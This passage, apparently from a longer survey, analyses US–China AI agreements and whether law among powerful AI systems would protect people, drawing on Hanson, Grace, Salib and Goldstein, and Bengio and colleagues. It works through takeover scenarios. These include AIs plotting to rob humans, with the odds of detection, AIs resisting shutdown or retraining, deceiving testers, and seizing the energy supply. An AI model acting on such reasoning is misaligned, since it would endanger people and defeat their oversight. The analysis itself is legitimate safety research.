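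Large buyers and insurers could put pressure on developers sooner than governments could, as they could on the operators of agents. An opinion piece in Observer expresses doubt that governments will agree quickly and urges banks, hospitals and retailers to settle on common contract terms for AI companies, including the right to suspend a system. Insurers have begun offering policies tied to independent audits against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Banks also offer developers a precedent for sharing embarrassing information. Since 2002 they have pooled anonymous records of fraud and system failures through an association called ORX, whose database now holds over a million events. But customers care most about harm that could reach them, so a bank has much less reason to punish a developer for secretly training a dangerous model that the developer never sells.

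### What the United States and China have agreed

When Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from both countries to start talking, according to Sanger. The Biden administration took about 18 months to negotiate an earlier one-sentence agreement that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The talks have moved forward a little since October. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel could help with Kreps's problem. If an American developer lost control of an agent and it broke into a Chinese network, Washington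 could warn Beijing before anyone there mistook the intrusion for an attack. But the warning would come from the party under suspicion, and Beijing would have no independent way to check it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the commitment covered "any military decisions", then only "major" actions and operations. An autonomous drone that picks its own target might break the first version but comply with the second. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement.

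Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's government objected. These controls may slow China down, but they don't work as a sanction for breaking an AI agreement unless the United States says what China could do to have them lifted. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement.

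Neither report mentions inspections, and without them both governments must rely on spies and on each other's word. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even if they agreed there to limit training runs, Trump would find it hard to prove that American companies were complying. Under the accord, he would receive reports from auditors hired by those companies, and Xi would have little reason to believe them.

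## Could law hold among AI systems that people cannot overrule, and would it protect people?

Auditors, inspectors and treaties are useful only while people can overrule the AI systems being checked. If people lost that ability, they would depend on whatever order the AI systems kept among themselves. There is a reasonable case that several AI systems of similar strength could be governed by a shared law, but a much weaker case that this law would protect people.

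### Choosing a country to retire in

Around 2010, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a law with future AI systems than about sharing values with them. He compared the question to choosing a new country. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place where they could prosper, find people they liked and live without much fear of robbery or murder. They probably wouldn't choose it from a survey of the residents' values. A retiree needs even less, because the locals only have to respect the retiree's property, not value their skills.

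Hanson expects people to be in the retiree's position once AI systems are far more capable than people. They might earn very little, but they could live comfortably on their savings in an economy they no longer ran. If they owned only 1% of an economy 1,000 times its present size, they would own ten times as much as the whole economy contains today.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson considers what people have to fear from powerful strangers. Rich strangers may outbid them for scarce things, such as houses with sea views, but anyone with savings can survive that loss. War and theft are more serious. Hanson thinks that large societies prevent these mainly through commitments and by monitoring important acts, and that empathy with distant strangers plays little part. He doesn't claim that the values of AI systems make no difference. He also mentions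 that most horses, which had no savings, could no longer earn their keep after cars replaced their labour.

Law can restrain even those who don't care about it, provided they expect somebody to enforce it. This is one reply to the objection that if developers could make AI systems reliably law-abiding, they could probably give them other good values too. Hanson's argument therefore depends on an enforcer that still works when people are weak. It also depends on AI systems applying the same law to people as to each other. Hanson recommends working towards this, but he doesn't show that AI systems would agree to it.

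### A majority that sides with the victim

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, at first doubted that law could restrain AI systems much more powerful than people, but took the idea more seriously after working out how such a law might enforce itself. If only one powerful AI and one person were involved, the AI would gain by taking the person's property whenever the property was worth more than the effort of taking it plus anything the person might produce with it. Grace points out that other AI systems might intervene.

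Without law, the strongest coalition can rob everyone else, and the fighting makes the whole group poorer. On Grace's account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked, so a strong attacker faces an even stronger majority. Members count according to their power, so a million weak people might matter less than one strong AI. As in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott, members who lost nothing must be willing to punish the attacker. People could benefit from this even if they contributed no force.

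A would-be robber could escape punishment by persuading a majority to change sides at the same moment. But it has to approach other members to do this, and any of them may report it. Members who keep quiet also risk punishment by the majority for having known about the plot. A plot that needs more recruits is therefore more likely to be discovered.

Law of this kind weakens as power becomes concentrated. Suppose, for example, that ten AI systems have equal power, and one that wants to seize people's property needs five recruits to form a majority. If each system it approaches has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases. Now suppose one system has 40% of the power and six others have 10% each. The strongest system needs only two recruits, so its plot stays secret in 0.8², or 64%, of cases. If the plotter would lose as much from exposure as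 it would gain from success, the plot is a good gamble only in the second case. A system with more than half the power needs no recruits.

Grace adds that the number of powerless people makes no difference to whether the law holds, which depends on how many powerful parties there are and how hard it is for them to organise a majority against it. But a thousand copies of one model that reliably act together should count as a single party, so a world with millions of AI agents might have only a handful of independent parties.

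The 20% figure is also only an assumption. None of the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face intrusion reported it to a person. If each recruit had a 2% chance of reporting a plot, a plot with five recruits would stay secret about 90% of the time. AI systems might be more willing to report a plot to one another, especially if it threatened their own property, but nobody has tested this among systems with property to lose.

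### Why a successful robbery might worry the robbers

Some AI systems might refuse to join even a plot to rob people that was sure to succeed. Once a majority has robbed one minority, its members have more reason to expect another robbery, and some of them will be in the next minority. Suppose an AI system has property worth 100 and would gain 5 from robbing people. If the robbery created a 10% chance of later losing its original 100, the expected loss of 10 would outweigh the gain. But if people owned so much that its share was worth more than 10, the robbery would be worthwhile.

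This fear of precedent might be stronger among AI systems than among people, because new models overtake old ones quickly. A system that expects to be among the weaker ones in a few years has reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob the weak. Working people have a similar reason to protect pensioners' property, since most workers expect to grow old.

The risk of exposure and the fear of precedent don't depend on human feelings. But Grace acknowledges that human law may also partly depend on compassion and conformity, which AI systems might lack. Most people probably wouldn't rob the elderly even if they knew they would get away with it, so the safety of the elderly doesn't show how much the law protects them. She suggests looking instead at groups that many people would be willing to rob, such as criminals or hated minorities. She thinks even these groups usually fare better than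 they would without law, though she hadn't studied the history in detail.

### An order that leaves people out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different answer. It first questions whether there would be several AI systems of comparable strength, since one might gain a decisive lead or, as Wei Dai suggested, several might combine. The supplement treats this as a hard question, then considers what would happen if many separate AI systems kept the peace among themselves.

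Two AI systems could promise to leave each other's property alone without accepting that most of the Earth belongs to people. An AI that took from people wouldn't necessarily seem untrustworthy to other AIs. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them. Property rights offer little protection when the owners can't enforce them and the strong gain nothing by respecting them. The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all major decisions, and predicts that people would end up running it, although nobody could say when or how.

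AI systems might also be able to check each other's promises in ways that people can't. One could inspect another's mind to see whether it intended to keep an agreement. If that proved too difficult, they could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted. People couldn't safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

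These methods weaken Grace's argument about precedent. If AI systems can verify one another's commitments, they can agree to rob people but never each other, and each can trust the others to keep the agreement. The same inspections would make it harder for one AI to plot against another. Better verification could therefore strengthen the order among AI systems while removing one of their reasons to include people in it.

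The comparisons with hens and mice leave out that people can sign contracts, describe a theft and warn one AI about another. Colonial history shows that such abilities may not be enough to protect them. European powers fought one another for centuries but still divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves. In 1900, rivals including Britain, France, Germany and Russia sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer uprising. European powers often applied different rules to outsiders than to one another, so a ruler outside Europe who signed treaties and relied on the European balance of power for protection could be disastrously wrong.

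However, Siam (now Thailand) stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Rivalry among strong parties can protect a weak one if each would rather leave it alone than see a rival take it over. The weak party loses that protection if the strong parties agree to divide it up.

Grace warned about an obvious dividing line between people and machines for the same reason. If everyone can see the line, AI systems may expect one another to take the machines' side. The plotter in the earlier illustration then doesn't have to approach any recruits and risk being reported. A clear line also makes the robbery less of a precedent, because no equally obvious line separates one group of machines from another. If this cut an AI system's chance of being robbed later from 10% to 2%, its expected loss would fall to 2, and a share worth 5 would be tempting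 because it exceeds that loss.

Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among many different kinds of machines and human–machine combinations, with trade and friendships between people and machines. She thinks separate laws for the two groups are a terrible idea. Hanson also recommends that people and AI systems live among each other and use the same institutions. Following this advice might make a robbery of humans harder to organise, but a capable AI could still tell who was human if it had a reason to.

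Order among AI systems therefore requires several independent parties, none close to a majority on its own, and a good chance that plots will be discovered. For that order to include people, the AI systems must also either care about people or have something to lose by excluding them.

### Rights that give AI systems something to lose

Current law already treats people as owners and AI systems as property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, a co-author of *The Polarity Problem*, propose partly removing this distinction. They would let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them, as corporations already can. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

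Salib and Goldstein start with an AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. In the Virginia Law Review version, they explain that an AI sharing 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement sharing 80%. The owner therefore has reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so, as in Saklakov's model, it has reason to resist and people have reason to act first.

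The model for this conflict is the prisoner's dilemma from the components trade, with payoffs a thousand times as large. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing, so both attack. An attack here is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, so neither side can count on retaliating the following week.

More familiar legal remedies don't change this. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. If the two sides signed a promise not to attack and one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AI systems would believe in a right not to be switched off, because it would limit people's options without giving people anything in return.

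Ordinary contracts are easier to enforce and benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use as it likes. If either side failed to deliver, the result would not be catastrophic, and a court could order it to pay. In the model, each side gains 3 from each completed deal. An attack still gains the attacker up to 5,000, but it ends the trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than 5,000, so a long future of small deals can be worth more than a successful attack.

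This total counts a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the discount is extremely small. With δ as the weight on the next deal, as in the components trade, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of deals would be enough. If δ is the chance that trade will continue, then even a 0.1% risk of a breakdown before each deal would make the attack more attractive than trade. If each deal were worth 30 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.994. The payoffs are arbitrary, as Salib and Goldstein point out, but in their model trade prevents an attack only if it is both valuable and likely to last.

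Trust matters even when trade is worth more than conquest, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, an AI should choose peace only when it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, to give those systems some reason to expect peace.

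Two studies of people support the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less religious violence in modern times. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies make the mechanism plausible, but the groups in them were much closer in ability than people and advanced AI systems would be.

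The rights would also change companies' incentives to build AI. Daniel Filan, in episode 44 of his podcast *AXRP*, asked Salib why a company would spend money on a system that could refuse to work for it. Salib accepted that some versions of the proposal would discourage companies from building such systems. Under another version, each AI would pay its developer a share of its income, up to a fixed limit. Safety tests are a related problem because an AI again has a reason to deceive its testers or resist if it knows that failing means being shut down or retrained.

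### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade can protect people only as long as they have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many others do, because of comparative advantage. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer ends up $200 better off if she hires the accountant and spends the half hour working for her clients.

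An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. Suppose its main goal is to find prime numbers and it never has enough computer chips. People don't need advanced chips to survive, so the AI might pay them to maintain its servers, which would let it use every chip for mathematics.

The answer is different if the AI is short of energy. People need energy to live, and an AI that could do their jobs with less would have no reason to hire them. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

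Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Filan pointed out that AI systems might offer people less than they need to survive, or find it too much trouble to explain a job to them. Salib agreed that both were possible. The horses in Hanson's example may still have been useful for some jobs after cars arrived, but too few people were willing to pay for their keep.

Cai, Lu and colleagues reach an even less hopeful result in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), a mathematical study of trade between agents. In their model, money circulates between two agents, and each decides how much to spend on the other's products and how much to keep. If one agent stops buying while the other continues, it eventually collects all the money. An agent therefore keeps buying only if its partner's products are worth at least twice as much to it per dollar as its own. Refusing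 to trade is always an equilibrium. With more agents, in some equilibria the most powerful ones provide nothing of value to the weaker ones.

These results depend on fixed spending habits and a fixed value for every dollar spent, so prices can't fall to attract buyers. They are a poor forecast of a real economy, but they show that a large difference in ability doesn't guarantee trade, even when both sides could gain from it.

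Peace could also fail if both sides knew when people would stop being useful. It could unravel backwards from that date, as honest trade does when both agents know which week is the last. Salib told Filan that peace requires both sides to believe that trade might continue indefinitely. Filan half-jokingly suggested that people should avoid researching whether it would. Salib thought it was probably still better to know, because early laws might steer the economy towards keeping people useful.

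### As AI systems grow stronger

Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs rights could help protect people from systems in a wide middle range of power, but they don't claim it would work for every AI. People can switch off a weak system, so it doesn't need rights to keep it peaceful. A system that could defeat people while losing almost nothing, and didn't need their work, would gain nothing by trading with them.

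They illustrate the bargaining with a fight over 100 units of resources that destroys 20 of them. With an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each side can expect 40 units from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. The first row of the table shows their example, and the other rows extend it to stronger AI systems.

| AI's chance of winning | Units destroyed by a fight | Least people should accept | Most the AI should let people keep |
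|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 95% | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 99% | 1 | About 1 | About 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row needn't be a disaster, because 2% of a vastly larger economy could support everyone in comfort, as in Hanson's retirement scenario. But a deal made in one row would have to hold in the next. An AI that agreed to leave people 24 units would have reason to reopen the agreement once it could win more easily, and by the last row it would have no selfish reason to leave them anything.

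The rights might even speed this up, since an AI could use its earnings to buy computing power or political influence. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to attach duties to the rights. An AI wouldn't be allowed to invest in weapons or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. They also advise against giving AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. An AI with property could be fined for small breaches, whereas one that already expects to be shut down has little to lose. The fines would have to reflect how much closer a breach brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if the breach had caused no harm yet.

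Salib and Goldstein also want people to keep some way of making a fight damaging for an AI. One of their examples is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI attack. This would hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and it would raise the number in the table's second column. It would protect people only if the AI could neither disable the system first nor do without new chips.

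The duties depend on courts and regulators that can still punish an AI. Once people can't enforce them, other AI systems would have to, which raises the question of Grace's majority again. If thousands of AI systems held property and contracts under the same laws and courts as people, they would have a reason to enforce the duties, because an attack on that legal system would threaten their own wealth too. But they could also set up new courts that honoured contracts between machines and ignored those with people. That would take some effort, so shared courts offer people some protection, though probably less as AI systems get better at coordinating.

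Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are more pessimistic about any bargain with an AI that wants to preserve itself. They expect it to keep a deal only until it can take over. While it is weak, it has reason to hide its goals and appear cooperative, so a long record of honoring small contracts would be little evidence of how it would act later. They argue that negotiation works when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, as between two nuclear powers.

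Bengio and colleagues also doubt that AI systems would go on needing people. A predator has to leave some of its prey alive, but an invasive species competes with native ones for the same place in nature and may drive them out. They think AI systems would be more like an invasive species, because developers design them to do work that people do now.

Their argument is mainly about the balance between people and AI, so it doesn't rule out Grace's possibility that AI systems would balance one another and protect people as a side effect. But people would then depend on a balance in which they had little power, among systems that might lose their reasons for including them. Bengio and colleagues would avoid that position, either by not building superintelligent agents or by first finding a way to make them safe by design.
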